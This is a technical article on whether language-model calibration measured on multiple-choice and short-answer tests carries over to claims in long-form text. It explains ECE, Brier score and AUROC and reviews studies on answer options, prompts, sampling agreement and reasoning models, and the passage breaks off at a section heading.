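# Whether confidence measured on closed-format questions carries over to open-ended text

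## Confidence, calibration and how closed-format tests measure them

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a language model attaches to its answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Researchers mostly measure it on closed-format questions (multiple choice, true/false, or questions with a short factual reply), which have one scorable answer. People mostly read longer answers that mix true and false statements. If closed-format results predict how reliable those statements are, researchers can use them in place of a more laborious test of long answers. Otherwise, a good score may lead readers to trust text they should check.

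Suppose a model is asked "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" and answers "Michio Sugeno" with 90% confidence. The question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A grader needs only the reference answer to mark the reply, and after a few thousand such questions, anyone can compare the model's stated confidence with the share of replies that were correct. If a user then asks the same model for a biography of Sugeno, the text might contain thirty claims, many of them dates of degrees, appointments and prizes, none with a stated confidence. It is unclear how much a reader can conclude about those dates from the SimpleQA result. Wei and colleagues used short questions because they are far easier to grade, and left open whether a model that gives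 factual short answers also writes factual long ones.

Developers of current models rarely publish calibration results, even for closed-format questions. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Some outside leaderboards do publish them. For example, Scale AI reports calibration error as well as accuracy for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions.

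### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that an answer or a single claim is correct. The usual formal definition of calibration comes from work on image and document classifiers by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

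If a model is well calibrated, 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If only six out of ten such answers are correct, accuracy is 0.6, and the gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence. Ten answers are too few to establish much, though, because a model whose true rate is 80% gets six or fewer right about one time in eight. Calibration is a property of a large population of answers, not of any single answer.

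A model that gives 0.7 to everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. If all thirty claims in the biography carried this 0.7, the reader could expect about nine errors but couldn't tell which claims were wrong. Finding them requires ranking, the ability of a confidence score to put correct items above incorrect ones, whatever the numbers are. A score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every correct claim gets 0.95 and every false one gets 0.85, a reader who knows to set the cutoff between those values can remove all the errors, but one who takes 0.85 at face value will believe the false claims.

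Calibration and ranking are independent because rescaling confidence values without changing their order can change calibration but not ranking. The common practical example is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores (logits) by a constant T before they are converted into probabilities. This flattens the probabilities if T is above 1 and sharpens them if T is below 1. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes fitting T on 1,000 multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions, which improves calibration and, according to the paper, cannot affect ranking. The ranking claim is exactly true when each item has one score for true against false, but only approximately true with four options. For example, if one question has option probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, and another has 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, a temperature of 0.5 changes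 the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.85, which reverses the order of the two questions.

### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Three summary numbers recur in this literature. Each is computed from two values per item i, a confidence pᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N items into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin Bₘ by its size:

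ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct item has a higher confidence s⁺ than the confidence s⁻ of a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

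Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level. The table applies all three to ten answers, six of them correct, under four ways of assigning confidence. The ECE uses ten equal-width bins.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to all ten | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
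| 0.8 to five (four correct), 0.4 to five (two correct) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 to the six correct, 0.85 to the four incorrect | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The AUROC of 0.71 comes from comparing each of the six correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the scores tie in 10, and the incorrect answer has the higher score in 2. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24.

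The Brier score measures both calibration and ranking. When confidence scores take only a few distinct values, it equals exactly a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, plus the average squared calibration gap, minus the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. Here the first term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the calibration term is 0.04 for the constant 0.8, and the ranking term is 0.04 for the split into 0.8 and 0.4. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true probability. The ECE is not, since a constant equal to the overall accuracy brings it to zero. But the Brier score depends on the test's difficulty through the a(1 − a) term. A constant, perfectly calibrated score gets 0.25 on a test with 50% accuracy and 0.09 on one with 90%, so Brier scores from a quiz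 and a biography can't be used to compare calibration directly.

The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Widening the bins from 0.1 to 0.2 puts all ten answers in the last row of the table into one bin and lowers the ECE from 0.37 to 0.31, though the answers and scores are unchanged. Papers also differ in which predictions they count. Some use only the probability of the answer the model chose, while others use the probabilities of all the options. Scale AI's leaderboard uses a root-mean-square version, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Comparing ECE values from different papers therefore requires checking how each was calculated.

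*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) separates two ways to compute AUROC for long text: macro-AUROC, over pieces of text from all answers together, and micro-AUROC, which compares only pieces of the same answer. Other papers use these labels differently, so "pooled" and "within-answer" are clearer. A model can reach a high pooled AUROC by giving high confidence to everything in a biography of Einstein and low confidence to everything in a biography of a minor official, but this doesn't help a reader find the errors in either one. Only within-answer AUROC measures whether a wrong date gets lower confidence than the correct dates in the same biography.

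In one experiment in the same paper, Amit and colleagues found that calibration improved while ranking got worse. They compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, where one model in each pair had been trained to reason at length before answering. The tasks were long and had exactly checkable outputs, such as matrix products. The reasoning models had better accuracy and ECE but worse AUROC. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the gain in ECE to the higher accuracy alone.

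### Four ways to get a confidence in a closed format

All these formulas need a confidence value, but a language model has no single official one. Calibration studies of transformer-based language models, the kind in use today, began around 2020 with the probabilities of tokens and whole sequences, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Later papers cite a broader early study from the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), for the self-judged probability described below. It mainly covered base models, which have learned only to predict text, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It tested the probability of the option letter on a large scale and asked models to judge their own answers. Together with stated confidence and sampling agreement, these make four measures of confidence.

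To get the *probability of the option letter*, the tester prints the question with lettered options and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The tester takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's answer, and its probability as the confidence. This needs only one pass through the model, but it requires token probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. The confidence also depends on the prompt format and on the other options, since the letters compete for probability. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues) found that it combines uncertainty about which answer to choose with uncertainty about the format of the reply. For questions with a short written reply, testers instead multiply the probabilities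 of the reply's tokens, often with a correction for length.

To measure *self-judged probability*, or P(True), the tester gives the model a fresh prompt containing a question and a proposed answer, either the model's own or someone else's, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The tester then divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False", as *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) describes. Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration when the prompt contained no worked examples, with P(True) values typically close to 50%. Calibration became reasonable with twenty examples in the prompt, and on short answers it improved further when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. Because P(True) concerns one statement at a time, it can also be applied to a single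 claim taken from a biography.

*Stated confidence* is the probability a model writes when prompted for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prompts for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among four options. It counts refusals and unreadable replies as random answers at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are. Other testers ask for a probability for every option and rescale these to add up to one, or let the model choose from phrases between "very low" and "very high" and convert the phrase into a number. Most tests of commercial models use stated confidence because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

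To measure *sampling agreement*, the tester asks the same question many times with random sampling switched on, groups the replies that give the same answer, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 replies name Sugeno, the confidence is 0.7. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and grouped replies by matching text. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 replies and had another language model group those with the same meaning. They also corrected an upward bias in this measure. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, one will usually lead by chance in 50 samples, and the leading share will average about 0.56. Choosing the answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half removes this bias.

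Agreement differs from correctness because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean agreement of 0.835 on SimpleQA, but 48% of its answers were correct.

These methods can give quite different results for the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) evaluates open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. It compares each base model with its post-trained version, which has been further trained to follow instructions. The table gives ECE for three of the larger models, first for the base version and then for the post-trained version in its normal chat format.

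| Method | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Qwen3 (30B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.25 |
| P(True) | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.32 |
| Stated percentage | 0.17 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

Post-training made calibration worse in every cell. The differences between the rows are harder to interpret because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options of each question, so three quarters of the items are false by design. The probabilities of the option letters must sum to one, but the other two methods present each option separately, so a model that tends to agree with any option will endorse several. This set-up probably explains part of the very high error for stated percentages.

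When only the chosen answer counts, newer models do much better with stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models and found ECEs from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the 15 had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, since its Brier score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 both round to 0.103. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a better example, because both answered about 69% of the questions correctly but had ECEs of 0.198 and 0.096, respectively.

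### Three senses of "carry over"

Suppose a model has an ECE of 0.10 on multiple-choice questions. Someone who expects this to carry over to the biography might mean that the error will stay the same size, that models and methods will rank in the same order, or that a tool fitted on the short questions will still be useful, and any of these can be true without the others.

The calibration error carries over in size if it is also about 0.10 for the claims in the biography. This is the most demanding sense of carrying over, and a reader who wants to take 0.8 as "right four times in five" needs it. The size of the error often differs even between two closed-format tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found a mean stated confidence of 88% against 79% correct answers. But the models were overconfident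 on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In a task about life expectancy that let the researchers set the difficulty, stated confidence on the hardest items was 34%, while the true probability of success was under 10%. The researchers' explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. If so, a biography full of obscure dates will show more overconfidence than an easy quiz even if the format has no effect.

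*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean stated probability was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. Selection accounts for some of the gap, since a model that picks the problems it rates as solvable will pick many that it has overrated. Still, nobody could have predicted an ECE of 0.513 from the same model's error on a closed-format test.

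The **order** carries over if the better calibrated of two models on a closed-format test is also better calibrated in long text, or if the best confidence method on the test is also the best in long text. Someone choosing between models only needs the order to carry over. Three models with ECEs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on short questions and 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 on long answers keep their order, though each model's ECE rises by 0.20. The order can also change when the questions stay the same but the confidence method changes. On SimpleQA, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest ECE of five models by stated confidence, at 0.20, and GPT-5.4 was third at 0.52. By sampling agreement on held-out samples, GPT-5.4 was second at 0.18, just behind Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Claude was third at 0.35. A comparison across formats therefore has to keep the confidence method fixed,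 or a difference between methods will look like an effect of format. It also has to name the metric, since a model can keep its rank by ECE and lose it by AUROC.

A **fitted method** uses labelled short answers to fit a recalibration, which is a function that maps raw scores to better calibrated ones, or to train a separate confidence estimator, and then applies the result to long text. A developer with thousands of graded quiz answers but no graded biographies would want this to work. A recalibration that turns 0.8 into 0.6 works on biographies only if 60% of the biographical claims with a raw score of 0.8 are right. The raw scores can be poorly calibrated, as long as the relation between score and accuracy is the same in both formats.

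Kadavath and colleagues found evidence both for and against calibration carrying over between tasks, though their work predates 2023 and did not test claims in prose. They looked briefly at models trained with human feedback, which were badly overconfident on multiple choice, and found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected calibration on three different tests. Their trained estimator transferred less well. It predicted whether the model would get a question right before the model had answered, and its training labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. After training on trivia alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic. But its Brier score on arithmetic was worse, at 0.194 against 0.042 for an estimator whose training had included arithmetic, and Kadavath and colleagues describe its calibration on unfamiliar tasks as often quite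 poor, mostly because of underconfidence. Its ranking was also worse on a task of completing story passages, with an AUROC of 0.606 against 0.853 after training on that task.

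## How answer options and prompts affect measured confidence

Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions and can only guess at the other 40. If every question has four options, the model gets its 60 right and guesses about ten more correctly, so it scores about 70%. An average confidence of 0.70 then matches its accuracy. Without the options, a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right, so accuracy falls to about 60%. The same average confidence is now about 10 percentage points too high, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

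More generally, a model that knows a share a of the answers and guesses the rest among k options can expect

accuracy = a + (1 − a) / k

With four options, guessing raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points if the model can answer 90% of the questions without guessing, and by almost 24 points if it can answer only 5%. Options can therefore hide the most overconfidence on hard questions, such as those about obscure dates.

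Removing the answer options can improve ranking while worsening calibration. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 1.0 on questions it can answer without guessing and 0.25 on its guesses, which matches the chance of guessing correctly among four options. The ECE is 0, but the AUROC is only 0.93 because the ten lucky guesses have the same score as the 30 unlucky ones. Without options, the same two confidence values give an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 1.00, since every low-confidence answer is now wrong.

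The models in the next experiment did not cut their confidence in guesses to almost zero when the answer options were removed, although doing so could have kept them calibrated.

### The same questions with and without options

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same questions in two formats. In one, the model wrote a short answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the other, it chose among the correct answer and three false ones written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from SimpleQA, FaVIQ (built from questions people had asked) and the easier trivia set TriviaQA. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their error levels are out of date, but the design shows the effect of answer options when the questions stay the same.

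The table gives some of the results. The "guessing only" column applies the formula above, with the accuracy without options as a.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy without options | Guessing only | Accuracy with options | ECE without → with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 35% | 51% | 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 31% | 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3 (70B) | 13% | 35% | 56% | 0.760 → 0.239 |
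| FaVIQ | GPT-4o | 56% | 67% | 81% | 0.315 → 0.036 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 90% | 92% | 96% | 0.071 → 0.083 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 (70B) | 83% | 87% | 91% | 0.070 → 0.026 |

In every row, showing the options raised accuracy by more than blind guessing would. A model may recognise an answer it couldn't produce, or rule out some of the false ones, which may be easy when a small model wrote them. Options occasionally did harm too. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 (8B) corrected 119 wrong answers when it saw the options but changed 57 right answers to wrong ones.

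Chhikara compares the fall in ECE to the finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A simpler explanation seems to be that the options raised the model's accuracy and barely changed its confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini's mean confidence on SimpleQA was about 0.83 without options and 0.79 with them. Higher accuracy then accounts for about 0.39 of the 0.43 drop in ECE, and lower confidence for about 0.04.

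On TriviaQA, the ECE of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo rose slightly when they saw options. Chhikara suggests that easy options inflate confidence, but this can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o got 95.6% of the questions right, so even a confidence of 1.0 on every answer would produce an ECE of only 0.044. At least 0.039 of its 0.083 ECE must therefore come from underconfidence. The prompt may be part of the cause. Its free-response version includes worked examples that give a confidence of 91 for Paris as the capital of France and 81 for Irvine being a city in California. A model that imitates such values will look underconfident on questions it almost always gets right.

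The size of the error did not carry over between the two formats, but the order of the models mostly did. In Chhikara's figures, the rank correlation between the nine models' ECEs with and without options is 0.95 on FaVIQ, 0.83 on SimpleQA and 0.65 on TriviaQA. These correlations are weaker evidence of carry-over than they seem, because when all models state similar confidence, the most accurate one has the lowest ECE in either format. The order may therefore reflect how much each model knows more than how well it judges its own answers.

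The results on dates are the most relevant to biographies. On SimpleQA's date questions, the nine models' average ECE was 0.72 without answer options and 0.26 with them. A model writing a biography has no options to choose from, so 0.72 is the better guide, although answering a short question still differs from writing a paragraph.

Comparisons that change the questions along with the format are harder to interpret. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on free-response and multiple-choice questions. Its ECE was about 0.4 on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short free-response factual questions, often about little-known subjects. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has four to ten options, its ECE ranged from about 0.10 in economics to 0.49 in engineering, a range that includes the PopQA figure. Because the questions, prompts and number of attempts all differed,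 these results can't isolate the effect of the options, but they do show that ECE can differ by almost 0.4 between subjects within one format.

### Option probabilities that rank answers but overstate them

Confidence on multiple-choice questions can be measured by the probability a model assigns to the option letter, as well as by the confidence it states. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, studied these probabilities in 14 chat models, using five multiple-choice datasets and two prompt wordings, with almost 600,000 prompts in all. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, which fits other evidence that post-training harms calibration.

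The same probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model at 87%, had an average AUROC of 0.855, and Llama 3 (70B) reached 0.817. Falcon 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly, and its AUROC of 0.518 was barely better than chance. Across the 14 models, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with AUROC but only −0.21 with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues report the same pattern for 15 models in the version of the paper published in 2025. They expect more capable models to be better at separating right answers from wrong ones without becoming better calibrated.

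The first half of that prediction has better support than the second. With 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could still improve substantially as accuracy rises. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how well their confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76.

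Ranking answers by confidence is enough for some purposes, such as deciding when to abstain. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence cutoff and let the models abstain below it, which improved the models' scores under rules that deducted one or two points for a wrong answer. This kind of cutoff doesn't apply directly to a sentence in a biography, because the sentence has no option letter. The nearest substitute is the probability of its words, which depends heavily on the preceding text.

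### The text around an answer

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how the prompt affects confidence in five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model first wrote a short answer without seeing any options and stated the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they measured the probability of the answer's tokens. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers would not score lower merely because of their length.

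The average token score for an answer was 0.149 when it followed the bare question and the word "Answer:", and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt raised the average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 combinations. The average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, but scores went from below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations to above accuracy in all 20.

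Which method looked better also depended on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability under one prompt and a higher ECE under the other, and bootstrap intervals supported both results. A recalibration fitted under one prompt did not work under the other.

Most of the change came from telling the model what kind of answer to give. When Kim and Kang added an instruction to reply with only a short guess, the AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability affected the ranking much less. The instruction probably helped because a bare question lets the model begin with a name, a full sentence or some background, so a low token probability may reflect doubt about the wording rather than the fact. A biography can open in far more ways than an answer to a bare question.

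Changing the prompt seems to move the gap between the two methods less when questions have lettered options, but much of this apparent stability comes from the instruction to reply with a letter only, which the multiple-choice prompts already included. When Kim and Kang repeated the test with options on two of the datasets, the gap shifted by 0.071 in ECE and 0.043 in AUROC, compared with 0.287 and 0.189 in the main experiment. When the free-response test also started from a prompt that asked for a short guess only, the shifts were 0.113 and 0.050. Even with options, one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B, had ECE shifts of 0.343 and 0.148 on the two datasets. These figures describe how much the comparison moves, not which format is better calibrated.

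Graders of free-text answers also have to decide how closely an answer must match the reference, a choice they don't face with option letters. On three of the datasets, Kim and Kang found an average accuracy of 49% when they accepted answers that contained the reference or formed part of it, and 39% when they required an exact match. If confidence stays the same, the stricter rule raises measured overconfidence by 10 points.

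#### Who appears to have written the answer

P(True) and stated confidence can both depend on who seems to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by placing the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message. The table shows how much higher the ECE was when the answer was in the model's turn.

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase from "very low" to "very high" |
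|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, average of six open-weight models | +0.098 | +0.179 | +0.261 |
| MMLU without options, same models | +0.063 | +0.148 | +0.181 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | +0.077 | +0.087 | +0.113 |

The models were more confident in answers that seemed to be their own, and removing the answer options reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. Part of the difference in stated percentages may come from the wording, since the question referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The open-ended results include only these differences in confidence, so they can't show whether the models were better or worse calibrated without options.

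Confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question should add up to 100%, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found average totals of about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, for answers presented as the model's own, and 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's. A normal quiz would miss this inconsistency. Someone who scores claims from a biography one at a time also has no such total to check against.

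The phrasing of a correct answer also affects measured confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and in Kim and Kang's experiment, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first listed alternative. Across all four datasets, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the reference answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model. Rewording a correct answer could therefore change confidence more than replacing a wrong answer with a correct one.

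#### Small rewordings and larger changes

Zong and colleagues found that rewording a confidence prompt changed ECE little, while adding new content changed it more. When they paraphrased the prompt for GPT-4o mini and changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–20 or 0–100, the model's ECE on PopQA stayed between 0.38 and 0.41. In another prompt, they announced a reward for correct answers, a smaller one for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors, and added five principles about truthfulness and humility. Compared with a plain request for confidence, this lowered the ECE of GPT-5 mini from 0.172 to 0.104 and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 0.389 to 0.332. These figures include a forced best guess wherever the model first declined to answer. The reported rates imply that about 54% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong under the plain prompt and 55% under the longer one, so its ECE fell because its confidence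 values changed, not because its answers improved.

### Questions with several correct answers

Sampling agreement treats disagreement between repeated answers as doubt, which makes sense when only one answer can be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions about headaches, each of which a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 attempts. The first asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and all 18 correct replies name acetaminophen, so agreement is 0.9. The second asks for any over-the-counter drug that helps. Six replies name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, so agreement is 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second, even though both answers are correct and the model is as reliable as before.

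If a model answers correctly with probability c and spreads its correct answers evenly over m possibilities, each correct answer has an expected agreement of only c/m. With c = 0.9 and m = 6, that is 0.15.

To measure the effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. They used the same templates throughout. For example, one template asked for one person who won a certain prize between two dates, and they widened the dates to allow more correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 (70B), in percent.

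| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Sampling agreement was 3 points above accuracy on questions with one correct answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. Stated confidence was too high throughout, but the excess shrank from 47 points to 31. The same change in the questions thus made sampling agreement look underconfident and stated confidence look better calibrated. Sampling agreement also ranked answers less well on a mixture of all four kinds of question, where its AUROC was 0.753, than on questions with one correct answer, where it was 0.802.

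Agreement fell more for larger models as the number of correct answers rose. Between questions with one correct answer and those with six, it fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 0.056 for the 8-billion version. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to larger models' broader knowledge, since a model that has learned six prizewinners' names can alternate between them, while one that has learned only one will repeat it.

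The proposed remedy adds up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of counting how often one of them occurs. It raised the AUROC on the mixed questions from 0.753 to 0.767. But all the answers to a question share one score, so a reader can't use it to decide which of them is wrong.

A request for a biography is an extreme case of a question with many correct answers. Ten drafts about Sugeno may each include different true facts, and a real prize might appear in only three of them. If a tester counts the other seven drafts as disagreement, the prize gets a confidence of 0.3 only because those drafts mentioned other facts instead.

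### Long reasoning before a short answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before a short answer. The test usually remains closed, because the tester grades only the last line. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined this setting with up to 20 open-weight models, seven datasets and 685,000 responses. The tasks ranged from simple arithmetic to graduate-level science.

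Müller and colleagues first looked at the probability of the option letter. Many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. Reasoning models differed by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter, and the researchers observed that these models settled on an option early in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options before deciding, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. These two were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better. The cause of this difference remains uncertain because the developers don't disclose their full training methods.

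Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration can't repair collapsed scores because the information is gone. Their results can still be consistent with the AUROCs of up to 0.855 that Plaut and colleagues found in overconfident models. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 look identical on a calibration plot, but AUROC can be high if correct answers consistently get the higher score. Müller and colleagues judged the scores by calibration, not by AUROC, so their plots alone can't show that all ranking information has disappeared.

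In the second experiment, the models wrote free reasoning that averaged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on the hardest science questions. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and P(True) was often close to 1.0, with little relation to correctness in most models. A third method multiplied the confidence values for all the tokens, which drives the result towards zero in any long text. Even with 0.99 for every token, a 286-token response would score only 0.06. Of the four methods, only agreement between the final answers of ten responses gave well-calibrated scores.

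A short calculation suggests why agreement can work when a letter's probability does not. Let r stand for one possible reasoning text. The probability that the model ends up choosing option B is

P(B | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) · P(B | question, r)

A tester who reads the letter's probability after one response measures only how likely the model is to choose that letter given that response's reasoning. If the reasoning has just concluded that B is correct, the probability of B will be close to 1. Repeated sampling instead estimates the letter's probability averaged over the different reasoning the model might produce. If seven of ten responses argue for B and three for C, each with a final letter probability of 0.99, the agreement on B is 0.7. Müller and colleagues offer a similar explanation but don't claim to have established it.

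Despite their result, agreement among samples can still be unreliable, as the confident errors of Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA showed. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it in every sample, while mistakes in deriving a number can vary between samples.

The confidence score in these tests applies only to a verdict on one option or to a final number, not to the statements in the reasoning, which can include false steps even when the result is right. Sampled biographies can't be grouped by their final answer because they don't have one.

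### The formats behind current calibration figures

Most available calibration figures for recent models come from the formats described so far. The table lists what a confidence value refers to for each format.

| Source of the figures | Recent models include | Test format | Confidence refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam | Leading commercial models | Options or a short exact answer | The final answer |
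| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Four options | The chosen option |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Four options | Each option separately |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | SimpleQA questions | The short answer |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Short factual questions | The short answer or best guess |
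| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical conjectures | Success on the whole problem |

Humanity's Last Exam reports a single calibration error for questions with answer options, where the model can guess from the list, and questions without them, so the figure describes neither group exactly. The review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed that developers' own documents offer little help, although reports on models released since then may differ.

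None of the figures in the table measures confidence in the individual claims of a long factual answer. Amit and colleagues come closer by scoring separate pieces of long outputs, but a program can check those outputs exactly, which it can't do with a biography.

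## When calibration should survive free wording

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) contains the best argument that a closed-format result could hold for prose, which is that ordinary pretraining should leave a base model calibrated over the meanings of its answers, however it words them. There otherwise seems little reason to expect the result to hold, because measured confidence changes with the answer options, the prompt and the phrasing.

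### Classes of meaning

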